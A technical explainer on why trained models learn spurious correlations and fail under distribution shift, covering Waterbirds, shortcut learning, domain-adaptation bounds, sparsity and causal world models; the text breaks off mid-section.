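# How models trained on errors generalise to new conditions, and why they learn spurious correlations

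## Learning from errors, and what makes a learned pattern spurious

In machine learning, generalisation is a trained model's ability to give correct answers on inputs that were not in its training data. Researchers usually test it on new inputs of the same kind as the training examples, such as more photographs from the same collection. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is this ability on inputs from a source that differs from the training source in what it contains or how often each kind of input appears. A model that does very well on the usual test can still do poorly on OOD inputs.

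Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, so a network can do well at recognising cows by detecting grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that seemed accurate but failed to recognise a cow on a beach, and another that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Researchers call the link between grass and the label "cow" a spurious correlation, though they do not all mean the same thing by the phrase.

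### What a training step does

Supervised learning starts with examples already marked with the correct answer, called the label. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, use film reviews as an example, each labelled 1 for praise or 0 for complaint. The program describes each review by its features, which are properties of the input that a model can use to predict the label. One feature might be the number of words in the review that appear on a list of positive words, and another the number that appear on a list of negative words. The model multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and converts the total, z, to a number between 0 and 1 using the function 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The result, p, is the model's probability that the label is 1.

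A loss function then measures how far p lies from the label. With the standard choice, cross-entropy, the loss is −log p when the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) when it is 0. Jurafsky and Martin's sample review gets p = 0.70. If the review was in fact favourable, the loss is 0.36; if the reviewer hated the film, it is 1.2. Training lowers the loss by gradient descent, which nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. For this model, known as logistic regression, the nudge has a very simple form:

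new weight = old weight + rate × (y − p) × x

Here y is the label, x is the value of the weight's feature, and the rate is a number the developer picks to set the step size. The error, y − p, is the same for every weight, and only x differs between weights.

Jurafsky and Martin's worked example shows an odd consequence of this. All weights start at zero, so p = 0.5. The review is favourable and contains three positive words and two negative ones. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight on positive words rises to 0.15 and the weight on negative words rises to 0.10. After this one example, negative words slightly raise the predicted probability that a review is favourable. Further training corrects this because negative words also appear in reviews labelled 0, often without positive words. The correction depends on examples in which the two kinds of word don't appear together.

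Suppose two features always agree during training. The model has no bias term, both weights start at zero, and the learning rate is 1. On the first example, x = (1, 1) with the label y = 1, the score is 0, p is 0.5, and the error is 0.5. Each weight moves by 1 × 0.5 × 1, so both become 0.5. On a second identical example, the score is 1, p is 0.73, and both weights rise to 0.77. They stay equal however long training lasts. The developer may have wanted the model to use the first feature, the shape of a bird, and never thought about the second, the water behind it. The error shows that the answer was wrong or not confident enough, but not which feature should have produced it. When the features disagree for the first time, with x = (1, −1), their contributions cancel and p is 0.5, so the model can only guess on an input that the developer would have thought easy.

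Large neural networks share this property with the toy model, though they differ from it in many other ways. Jurafsky and Martin describe a neural network as logistic regression classifiers stacked on top of each other. They describe next-word prediction, the task behind language models, as classification in which every word in the vocabulary is a possible class. The larger difference is that a network builds its own features from pixels or text, whereas people designed the features of older systems by hand. The developer therefore no longer has a list of features from which to remove "water in the background".

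### Average error, and the assumption behind it

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The aim is a model with low expected loss on examples from some distribution P, the source of the data, with its own frequencies of inputs and labels. Nobody can compute that expectation, because nobody has all of P. ERM substitutes the average over the n training examples and picks the model parameters θ that minimise

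(1/n) × Σ loss(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

The substitution is sensible if the examples the model is later used on also come from P. Developers check the result on a test set, usually a random part of the data that they kept out of training. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the training and test data share a distribution because of this random split. The split makes only those two sets alike, so if both come from one hospital's records, the test doesn't measure how well the model will work at another hospital.

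An average also weights each kind of example by its frequency. A model that fails on every example in a subset making up 1% of the data loses one percentage point of accuracy. As long as the distribution doesn't change, relying on the grass behind the cow may be the right thing to do. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) studies a regression model whose input has a core part (the boat in a photograph) and a spurious part (the blue background), and proves a trade-off between the model's reliance on the spurious part and its test loss. Some reliance can improve performance on data from the training distribution, which is what ERM is meant to do.

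Problems start with distribution shift, a difference between the training distribution and the one the model is later used on. Textbooks classify shifts by what changes and what stays fixed. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the probability of each label given the input does not. For example, a clinic's patients may grow older, while a patient of a given age with given test results is as likely to be ill as before. In label shift, the frequencies of the labels change but the distribution of inputs for each label does not. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* recommends assuming label shift for diagnosis, because diseases cause symptoms. The University of Pennsylvania's *distribution shift* notes call this anti-causal learning, since the model predicts a cause from its effects. In concept shift, the relation between input and label changes, as when doctors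 redefine a diagnosis.

Label shift can cause many errors even when a disease produces a symptom at the same rate as before. Suppose the symptom appears in 80% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it. In a specialist clinic where half of the patients have the disease, 89% of those with the symptom are ill. In a general practice where 5% of patients have the disease, the figure is 30%. A model that learned in the clinic to predict the disease from the symptom will therefore be wrong about most people with the symptom in the practice.

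### Waterbirds

The standard small example of a spurious correlation is an artificial dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, in which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of labelled photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, gulls and mallards, are labelled "waterbird", and all other species are labelled "landbird". The backgrounds show either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). They put 95% of each class on the matching background in the training set, but split each class evenly between the two backgrounds in the test set.

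Their paper reports 4,795 training images in total and 56 in the smallest group. *ExMap* (2024) gives the counts for all four training groups, and *SwordBench* (2026) gives the same counts and those for the test set.

| Group | Training images | Test images | A rule that uses only the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | always right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | always wrong |
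| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | always wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | always right |
| Total | 4,795 | 5,794 | |

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the training images (95.0%), but on exactly 50% of the test images.

In this literature, a group is the set of examples that share both a label and a value of the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, and for the background rule it is zero. It reveals failures that average accuracy can hide, but computing it requires knowing which feature defines the groups. Sagawa and colleagues relied on prior knowledge for this, and in Waterbirds they knew the feature exactly because they had built it into the dataset.

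They then used ERM to fine-tune a ResNet-50, a standard image network, that had been pretrained on other photographs. It classified every training image correctly. On the test set, its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. (The average weights the groups by their shares of the training set, so it estimates accuracy under the original 95/5 pairing.) The network was not using the background alone, because its worst-group accuracy would then have been zero. The same kind of network, stopped after one pass through the training data, came much closer to that rule, with 93.8% average accuracy and 6.7% worst-group accuracy. The two networks therefore differ by 3.5 points in average accuracy but by more than 53 points in worst-group accuracy.

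The 60.0% calls for some caution because the smallest group has 56 training images, and any learner does worse on what it has rarely seen, whether or not it relies on the background. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) separated the effect of rarity from that of the spurious feature, using synthetic data in which groups differ only in the spurious attribute and its agreement with the label. Large models had about 55% error in their worst group. When the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise and kept everything else the same, a large model achieved the lowest worst-group error. This is decent evidence that the spurious feature causes the harm and that rarity alone does not, at least in data this simple.

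The even split of the test set also makes the accuracy estimate more precise. The test set contains 642 waterbirds on land, so an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about two percentage points. If the test set had kept the 95/5 pairing, it would have contained about 64, and the standard error would have been about six points.

The pattern also appears in datasets where nobody planned the correlation. Sagawa and colleagues found it in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair and only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. ERM's accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group. They also found it in MultiNLI, where a model must decide whether one sentence contradicts another. The crowdworkers who wrote the sentences tended to use words like "never" and "nobody" in the contradictions, so those words became a cue. Accuracy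 was 82.5% on average and 65.7% in the worst group.

*Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) describes the shift between the Waterbirds training and test sets as probably both covariate shift and label shift. Any label shift is small, since waterbirds make up 23.2% of the training images and 22.2% of the test images. Nearly all of the change is in how often each type of bird appears with each background. For a model that uses the whole picture, this is covariate shift, because an albatross in a forest is still an albatross and only the frequency of such pictures has changed. But it is concept shift for a model that uses only the background, because 85% of images with a water background show a waterbird in the training set and only 22% do in the test set. The type of shift therefore depends on which features the model uses as well as on the datasets.

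### Shortcut learning

Versions of this failure had been known for decades under different names. One of the oldest is the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues in its trainer's body language. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues grouped these cases under the term shortcut learning. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions.

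"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" classifies decision rules by the data they work on. Most rules do not fit even the training data. Some fit the training data but fail on new data from the same distribution, which is ordinary overfitting. Shortcuts work on new data from the same distribution but fail on out-of-distribution data. The solution the developer intended works on all three. Testing on held-out examples from the same distribution, the usual check for overfitting, therefore cannot detect shortcuts.

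One demonstration used pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small fully connected network learned to separate them and did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. It had learned to classify the objects by position. It could also have used their shape, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Which rule it learned depended partly on the network's design. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken this shortcut.

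Nothing in the training set identifies shape as the right answer, even though people who look at the pictures expect a rule about shape. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder".

### Spurious in what sense?

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, meaning that it arose by chance in the sample or that a third variable drives both quantities. This definition does not depend on who is judging. The usual test of causation is whether intervening to change one variable would change the other.

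Machine-learning researchers seldom use "spurious" this way. For *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) searched the Semantic Scholar database for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 papers with at least one citation and an open-access copy. They drew 200 at random, removed the irrelevant and low-quality ones, and added 16 papers that the remaining 49 often cited. Both authors coded these 65 independently and agreed on a set of categories. They then screened the other 513 papers, kept 222, and applied the same categories to them, for a final sample of 287.

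| Why a correlation counts as undesirable | Papers | Share of 287 |
|---|---|---|
| It does not generalise to unseen data | 126 | 44% |
| It is not relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| It is socially or ethically harmful | 80 | 28% |
| A human would not use it for the task | 53 | 18% |
| It is not causal | 12 | 4% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a paper could fall under several headings. The exact figures are moderately reliable. The search terms favour papers that mention spuriousness or shortcuts and would miss those that call the same problem dataset bias. Many of the papers also never define spuriousness, so the coders had to infer a meaning from each paper's motivation. Still, a gap between 4% and 44% is unlikely to be an artefact of coding.

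Each of the four working definitions depends on something that the data do not supply. Relevance depends on the task. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, one photograph shows an angler holding up a tench, and the angler is irrelevant only because the one permitted label is "tench". Human-likeness requires a settled account of how people do the task, and it is hard to reconcile with wanting medical systems that outperform doctors. Harmfulness requires a view about which outcomes count as harm. Generalisability, which looks the most objective of the four, requires a choice of new conditions, and Bell and Wang observe that its users rarely specify them. Any correlation would fail under some conceivable distribution, so requiring generalisation everywhere would make every correlation spurious.

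The definitions agree in many cases. For example, a network that diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital's marker on the X-ray has learned a spurious pattern under all of them. The cases where they disagree are more instructive.

Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, so the two correlate. Neither causes the other, so the correlation is spurious by the statistical definition. It is also very stable, and a model that predicted tides from peak brightness at night might do reasonably well for centuries. By the standard of generalisability, then, there is little wrong with it. But a correlation is only ever stable across some range of conditions, and a model trained under clear skies would presumably predict badly under cloud or beside a floodlit harbour.

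Symptoms are the opposite case. A fever helps to predict an infection, but lowering the fever does not remove the infection. Fever is therefore not causal, if a causal feature is one that changes the label when it is changed. It is not spurious in the statistical sense either, because the infection causes the fever, and doctors consider it relevant. A rule that allowed models to use only causal features would rule out most diagnosis. The synthetic data of Sagawa and colleagues have the same structure, because the program draws the label first and then uses it to generate the features that the model is supposed to use.

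The fever example also shows why a fall in accuracy after a shift is weak evidence that a feature was spurious. The probability that a patient with fever was ill fell from 89% in the clinic to 30% in the general practice. But fever was eight times as common among the ill as among the healthy in both places, so correcting for the new frequency of the disease would repair the predictions. In Waterbirds, the ratio itself changes. Water is 19 times as common behind waterbirds as behind landbirds in the training set, but equally common behind both in the test set, so the background no longer carries information about the type of bird, and no correction can recover it.

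A correlation can hold in new data and still be called spurious. Bell and Wang give the example of systems that detect abusive comments online. Abuse disproportionately targets minorities, so mentions of a minority group predict abuse, including in new data. But a model that uses this correlation will also flag harmless posts in which people describe themselves as gay or lesbian. People who call the correlation spurious object to how the model uses it.

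Surveys have tried to define "spurious" formally, with mixed success. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. Taken literally, that can't be true in the training data, because a model wouldn't learn the attribute unless it predicted the label there. The abstract of the published version, *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), has a more workable account that combines a judgement about the task with a prediction about the future. In this account, spurious features are non-essential to the input, and they are called spurious because their correlations tend to change when real-world distributions shift.

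Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the developer's judgement. A feature is core if the developer wants the model to use its relation to the label, whether or not that relation is causal. A spurious feature predicts the label in training but is not core, so the relation may fail elsewhere, and a rule that relies on such a feature is called a shortcut. A feature's status can change when the developer's aim changes, even if the data stay the same. Real ducks spend time on water, so a birdwatcher who sees a distant shape on a lake is right to take the lake into account. But the background in Waterbirds is spurious because the task is to identify the bird, whatever background it has been pasted onto.

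## What training data cannot settle

Even when the developer's aim is clear and every label is correct, several rules can fit the same training examples perfectly and still give different outputs on new inputs.

Training data constrain a rule only through its outputs on the training inputs, which are finite and don't include every input the model will receive. For any rule that fits the data, another rule gives the same outputs on those inputs and different outputs elsewhere. The two rules have the same training error, so the data give no reason to prefer either. But the learner ends up with one particular rule, so something other than the data must determine which one. Researchers call this the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever leads it to learn one pattern rather than another that fits equally well.

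### Grue, and a red pixel

People resist the premise about alternative rules because the alternatives look contrived. The philosopher Nelson Goodman addressed this in 1946 with a puzzle that *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) retells with an updated date. An object is "grue" if it is green until January 1, 2030 and blue thereafter. Every emerald examined so far has been green, which fits "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two rules predict different colours for emeralds in 2031.

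Whether "green" or "grue" is simpler depends on which colour words are basic, and observing more emeralds cannot determine which words those should be. The usual objection to "grue" is that it is needlessly complicated because its definition mentions a date. Goodman answered that people who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would say the same of "green", because they could define it only as "grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter".

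In a version by Aaronson and colleagues, a network learns to tell cats from dogs using training photographs that all happen to have a red top-left pixel. Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 if the pixel is red and 1 if it is yellow. The operation XOR, written ⊕, gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Since y is always 0 in training, the rules "output x" and "output x ⊕ y" give the same answer on every training photograph. On photographs with a yellow pixel, the second rule calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat. A neural network can represent the two rules almost equally easily. Nobody seriously expects a real network to learn the second rule, but the training data can't be the reason, because both rules fit them equally well.

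In Waterbirds, the background predicts the label, but 240 training images break the pattern, so a rule that uses only the background makes errors that training can correct. The red pixel, by contrast, is the same in every training image, so it carries no information about the label, and depending on it adds no training errors. A feature can therefore cause errors after a shift even if it never correlated with the label.

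### No Free Lunch

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a short version of the No Free Lunch theorems, based on counting functions. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible labels, and the learner has seen the labels of m inputs. Exactly k^(n−m) functions fit those labels. At any unseen input, these functions divide evenly among the k labels. A learner that considered all functions equally likely would therefore have a 1 in k chance of being right about an unseen input, however many examples it had seen.

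In their example, the inputs and labels are both numbered from 0 to 18, and the learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these three examples, and about 15 quintillion of them give 0 any particular label. Most people would guess that 0 goes to 0, from the rule f(x) = x. But the remainder when x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 is divided by 19 also fits the examples, and it gives 0 the label 9. The size of the family each rule comes from does not favour either one. Cubics as a whole are a larger family than straight lines, and so more likely to fit by accident, but there are 361 cubics that begin x³ − 4x², exactly as many as there are straight lines.

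Simple rules have worked well in the past, but the preference for them must come from something other than that success. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same count to a sequence of learning problems. After a learner has completely solved any number of them, the possible continuations still divide evenly among all the functions that the next problem might involve.

These theorems depend on treating every function as a candidate, and nearly all functions are patternless tables of labels. The theorems do not apply if we assume that the true function is smooth or depends on few features. Failure can still occur outside the support, which is the set of inputs that the training distribution can produce, because it requires only two reasonable candidates that agree on the support but differ outside it.

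*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction and illustrates it with the sine function. One ninth-degree polynomial stays within about 1% of sine between −π and π, but the two diverge beyond π. A network trained on sine values from that window, with x as its input, had a relative error of 0.3% inside the window and 156% between π and 3π. An identical network that received sin x and cos x instead had an error of 0.3% in both ranges. If the polynomial had been the true function, the second network's answers outside the window would have been 99.8% off. The two networks fitted the training data equally well, but by choosing sin x and cos x as inputs, the researchers had in effect already decided that the function was periodic.

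Aguilar and colleagues also give a limit on how well any test can tell two such candidates apart using data from the window. Let ε be the typical gap between the candidates there, σ the standard deviation of the label noise, and n the number of examples. For at least one of the two candidates, the test is right with probability at most Φ(√n × ε / 2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is a tenth of σ, 100 examples allow at most 69%, and reaching 95% requires at least about 1,080. More data from the same window can separate any pair that differs there at all. But for every n, some pairs are too close to separate, and if two rules agree exactly during training, as the two pixel rules do, no amount of data from the window is enough.

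### A bound on the error after a shift

If the new inputs resemble the old ones, one would hope for some limit on the damage. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved one. They call the training distribution the source and the later one the target. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from one group's email and then serves a new user. For every rule h in a class H of candidate rules,

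target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

The source error is the probability that h is wrong on an input from the source, and the target error is the same for the target. The divergence, d, measures how much the rate at which two rules in H disagree can differ between source and target inputs. It is twice the largest difference for any pair of rules. The best joint rule is the single rule in H with the lowest sum of source error and target error, and the last term, λ, is that sum.

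The proof compares h with the best joint rule, h*. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½d more often on the target than on the source, and on the source they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

Developers can estimate the source error from labelled training data. They can estimate d from unlabelled inputs, because checking whether two rules disagree does not require the true labels. But λ depends on target labels, which developers usually lack. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if λ is large, developers cannot make the target error small by making the two sets of inputs look alike.

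Now let H contain the two pixel rules, x and x ⊕ y, and let every new photograph have a yellow pixel. The rules give the same answer on every source photograph but different answers on every target photograph, so d is 2 and ½d is 1. The rule x is right everywhere, so λ is 0. A network that makes no training errors therefore has a target error of at most 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, which is true of any network. If only 30% of the new photographs had a yellow pixel, the bound would be 0.3.

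Aaronson and colleagues object that the bound becomes vacuous in a case where everyone expects generalisation to succeed. This is a fair complaint about its usefulness, but the bound is not loose for this H, because the rule x ⊕ y belongs to H, fits the training data perfectly and gets every new photograph wrong. The bound has to hold for every rule in H, including this one. If H contained only rules that ignore the pixel, and the share of cats stayed the same, the divergence would be zero. The bound therefore depends heavily on which rules the learner could have ended up with, and it takes that set as given.

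### What unlabelled inputs and wider coverage can add

An algorithm might try to do better by studying unlabelled inputs from the target. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines three assumptions that might guarantee success for such an algorithm: a small divergence, a small λ, and covariate shift, where the labelling rule stays the same. A small divergence and a small λ are enough together, but covariate shift, the assumption researchers invoke most often, cannot replace either of them.

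A counterexample illustrates the case of a large λ. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and each rule in H assigns the label 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. The training inputs are the odd multiples of some tiny step, all labelled 0, and the target inputs are the even multiples. Any interval contains almost the same share of each, so the divergence is tiny. No number belongs to both sets, so covariate shift holds whether the even multiples are all labelled 0 or all labelled 1. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so its two error rates on the target inputs add up to 1, and in at least one case it is wrong at least half the time.

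The paper also casts doubt on a popular remedy, giving more weight to training examples that resemble the target inputs. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with labels of 1 up to 0.7, 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and 1 above 0.9. All target inputs lie above 0.9. If their labels are also 1, ordinary training puts the cut-off at 0.7 and gets every target input wrong, while reweighting gets them all right. If the target labels are 0 instead, the results are reversed. The second case violates covariate shift, but the learner could not detect this from its data.

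Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, trace the difficulty to the choice of training examples. The classic No Free Lunch theorem uses a class containing every function, but three rules are enough to cause the problem when an adversary chooses the examples. Given any three different yes-or-no rules on an infinite set of inputs, at least two agree on each input, so some pair must agree on infinitely many inputs. An adversary can fill a training set of any size with those inputs, and the learner cannot tell which of the pair is correct. A guarantee for a model trained on short sums and tested on longer ones therefore covers only changes in length and does not carry over to, say, harder theorems.

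Yang and colleagues show that, for any fixed test distribution, one sample size is enough for all target rules if the class of rules is finite and the training distribution gives every input some probability. If the training distribution leaves some inputs out, this guarantee can fail even when it covers infinitely many others. For any class of at least three rules, and any test distribution that covers every input, they construct a training distribution under which no learner has the guarantee. At every sample size, some target rule leaves the learner with an error above a fixed level at least half the time. Some gaps are still harmless, because the rules that fit the training data agree on the missing inputs.

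Even if the training distribution has full support, a finite training set may contain no inputs that separate two rules. The rarer those inputs are, the more examples are needed. If they make up one in 10,000 inputs, a training set needs about 30,000 examples to have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

With strong enough assumptions, learners can generalise well beyond the region their training data cover. *Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) studies holomorphic functions, which are so smooth that a power series describes them around every point. Their values in one region therefore constrain their values in another. In the basic setting, every coordinate of a training input lies between −1 and 1, and the test inputs may all lie outside that range. With noise-free labels, the error still falls towards zero as the number of examples grows, provided the test inputs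 stay within a larger box whose size depends on how smooth the function is. Training data cannot confirm that a function remains this smooth where there are no data, so the assumption has to rest on knowledge of the subject. Many equations in physics are known to have solutions of this kind, but it is hard to think of comparable knowledge for a task such as recognising cats in photographs.

*From Approximation to Emergence* describes another approach, in which the learner must either produce a predictor with low error or reject the target sample.

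### Rules that depend on few features

Aaronson and colleagues wanted a condition that covers the pixel. Suppose each input has n features, and call a rule k-sparse if it depends on at most k of them. Assume that the true rule, f, is k-sparse, and that the learner outputs a k-sparse rule, h, that fits every training example. The guarantee needs a number of training examples, m, of the order of

m ≈ (d + k log n) / ε

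up to a constant and a further logarithmic factor. With high probability, every such h then has an error of at most ε on the training distribution. The same limit holds on any other distribution that matches it on the features that f and h use, and the remaining features can change in any way at all. In this formula d is no longer the divergence. It is the VC dimension of rules on k features, a standard measure of flexibility equal to the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. The term k log n is the price of not knowing which features matter. It is modest, since going from a thousand features to a million only doubles it.

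The proof works because neither rule depends on the other features, so changing those cannot alter how often f and h disagree. Matching only the features of the true rule, f, is not enough, because h may depend on others. For example, if f = x₁ and h = x₁ ⊕ x₂, and x₂ is 0 throughout training and 1 afterwards, then h agrees with f on every training example and disagrees with it on every later one.

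| | x₁ | x₂ | f = x₁ | h = x₁ ⊕ x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Test | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Test | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Even when x₁ has the same distribution in training and testing, h can be wrong every time. If k is 1, h is not permitted and the problem disappears. If k is 2, h is permitted, but its guarantee covers only test distributions in which x₂ stays at 0. A developer may be able to check which features h uses, but generally does not know which ones f uses.

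However, sparsity does not help with the most common kind of shortcut. When a bird's shape and its background always agree in training, a rule that uses only the background and a rule that uses only the shape each depend on one feature, so a preference for few features favours neither. The theorem remains true, but its condition fails when birds appear on backgrounds that don't match their shape.

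When the correlation is imperfect, a looser version of the theorem applies. It requires that any event involving the features of f and h that has a probability of at least ε in testing had at least r times that probability in training. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/r. In Waterbirds, landbirds on water make up 3.8% of the training images and 38.9% of the test images, and the ratio for waterbirds on land is similar. If the type of bird and the background were the only features involved, r would be about 0.1, and the shift would require roughly ten times as many examples. This increase is finite, unlike in the pixel example. For a large network, though, the VC dimension is so large that the formula gives no useful guarantee with 4,795 training images.

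The theorem's most debatable assumption is that inputs come already divided into the right features. Aaronson and colleagues state this as the first ingredient of their account and give sight and hearing as examples of natural divisions. In their grue example, the features are the time and whether the stone is an emerald or a sapphire. "Green" then depends on one feature and "grue" on two, so sparsity favours "green". But Goodman's imagined speakers would start from a different feature, whose value switches in 2030. In their coding, "grue" depends on one feature and "green" on two, so the same theorem favours "grue". Ebtekar and colleagues note more generally that any preference among hypotheses counts as a preference for simplicity in some description language.

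Aaronson and colleagues partly remove this dependence by proving a second version of the theorem, for rules that depend on k directions in the input space, where a direction can be any weighted sum of features. Rotating the coordinates then makes no difference, but the required sample size grows in proportion to n instead of log n. The second version does not solve the grue problem, because the switch in 2030 is not a weighted sum. In practice, the theorem is also hard to apply to photographs, because their given features are pixels and whether a picture shows a cat depends on a great many of them. The theorem would have to apply instead to features that the network learns during training.

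They also tried sparsity on real data. They trained a logistic regression model on census records of 81,451 Californians to predict who earned more than $50,000, then tested it on 58,797 Texans. The model used 711 columns of data and a penalty that pushes weights to exactly zero. Accuracy here is averaged over the two income classes.

| Columns the model used | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
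|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The models with 102 and 702 columns perform almost identically in California but differ by 9.5 points in Texas. This is fairly weak evidence for the theorem, and Aaronson and colleagues claim only an association. They compared the two states one column at a time, whereas the theorem concerns the joint distribution, and nobody knows which columns the true rule uses. Their data preparation may also explain some of the drop, since categories that occur only in California became columns of zeros in Texas. Still, a developer with no labels from Texas would have had little reason to avoid the 702-column model.

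### Robustness and causal models

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent must have learned if it already copes with a wide range of shifts. Their agent makes a decision to maximise a utility. For a classifier, the decision is the predicted label and the utility is the negative of the loss. A causal model of the environment is a graph of which variables cause which, together with the probability of each variable given its causes. A shift is an intervention that remaps a variable's values, for example by setting the variable to one value or adding a constant to it, or a random mixture of such interventions. Regret is how far the agent's expected utility falls short of the best possible.

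They prove that the agent's optimal decisions under all such mixtures determine the causal model of everything that influences the utility. If the agent is only nearly optimal, its decisions determine an approximate model, whose errors grow in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. Conversely, an agent that has the causal model can work out good decisions for these shifts.

The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the best decision changes. For example, suppose an agent must guess whether Y is 0 or 1, and Y is 1 with an unknown probability p greater than one half. An experimenter announces that they will force Y to 0 with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. The chance that Y is 1 is now (1 − q)p, and an optimal agent switches its guess from 1 to 0 when this chance falls below one half. If the agent switches at q = 0.375, the experimenter can infer from its decisions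 alone that p is 0.8.

The theorem applies only when the agent's decision does not affect the part of the environment that determines the utility. This is true of prediction but not of a robot moving through a factory. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to cases like the robot's. The best decision must also depend on the environment, since otherwise the agent has nothing to adapt to. Finally, the theorem covers "almost all" environments, excluding finely tuned ones in which some variable never affects the expected utility.

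Even unlimited training data from one distribution can leave the direction of causation unsettled. For example, fever and infection occur together, and their joint distribution is generally compatible with either one causing the other. Lowering every patient's temperature would make infections rarer only if fever caused them, so a model must have the direction right to predict well after that intervention. More records from the same clinic usually won't show which direction is right.

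The theorem applies only to agents that do well under every mixture of interventions on every relevant variable, including variables they cannot observe. ERM on a single distribution does not guarantee this, so the theorem does not imply that ordinary training produces causal models. In the idealised setting, the agent also receives information about which shift has occurred, whereas deployed classifiers usually receive no information about the new conditions. Some shifts, such as selection bias caused by a change in how people collect the data, do not fit the framework naturally.

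The theorem also doesn't show how an agent uses what it has learned. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result for agents that can pursue many different goals, but notes that the proof establishes only that the agent's policy encodes a model. The agent may or may not plan with that model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment.

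Robustness to a single shift requires much less than a causal model of the data. A classifier that ignored the background would do well on the Waterbirds test set without any model of why some birds live near water.

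## Mathematical results on which pattern gradient descent learns

When several rules fit the training data, the one a network learns depends on how gradient descent searches among them. Shortcuts have two fairly obvious explanations. One is that the core feature doesn't determine every label, so the most accurate model on the training distribution has to use the spurious feature too. The other is that the spurious feature is easier to use, which matters if the network has a simplicity bias, meaning an inductive bias towards patterns that are simple to compute or describe. In photos of cows on grass, for example, the grass is presumably simpler to detect than the cow. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, designed tasks to which neither explanation applies, and models trained in the ordinary way still relied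 on the spurious feature.

### Tasks that ought to be easy

Their tasks satisfy five conditions:

- The core feature alone predicts every label.
- Its distribution is the same in training and testing.
- Among examples with the same label, the spurious feature is independent of the core feature.
- The spurious feature takes only two values in training.
- The two features occupy separate coordinates of the input.

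Each condition excludes a known cause of failure. Without the fourth condition, for example, an input could contain many spurious coordinates that each agree with the label only slightly more often than chance. Their sum can separate the whole training set, and the classifier puts more weight on them as their number grows.

The simplest task of this kind has two features. The label y is +1 or −1, the core feature equals y, and the spurious feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. There are four possible inputs, like the four groups in Waterbirds. A linear classifier predicts the sign of a weighted sum of the features. The margin of an example is its label times this sum, so it is positive when the prediction is right.

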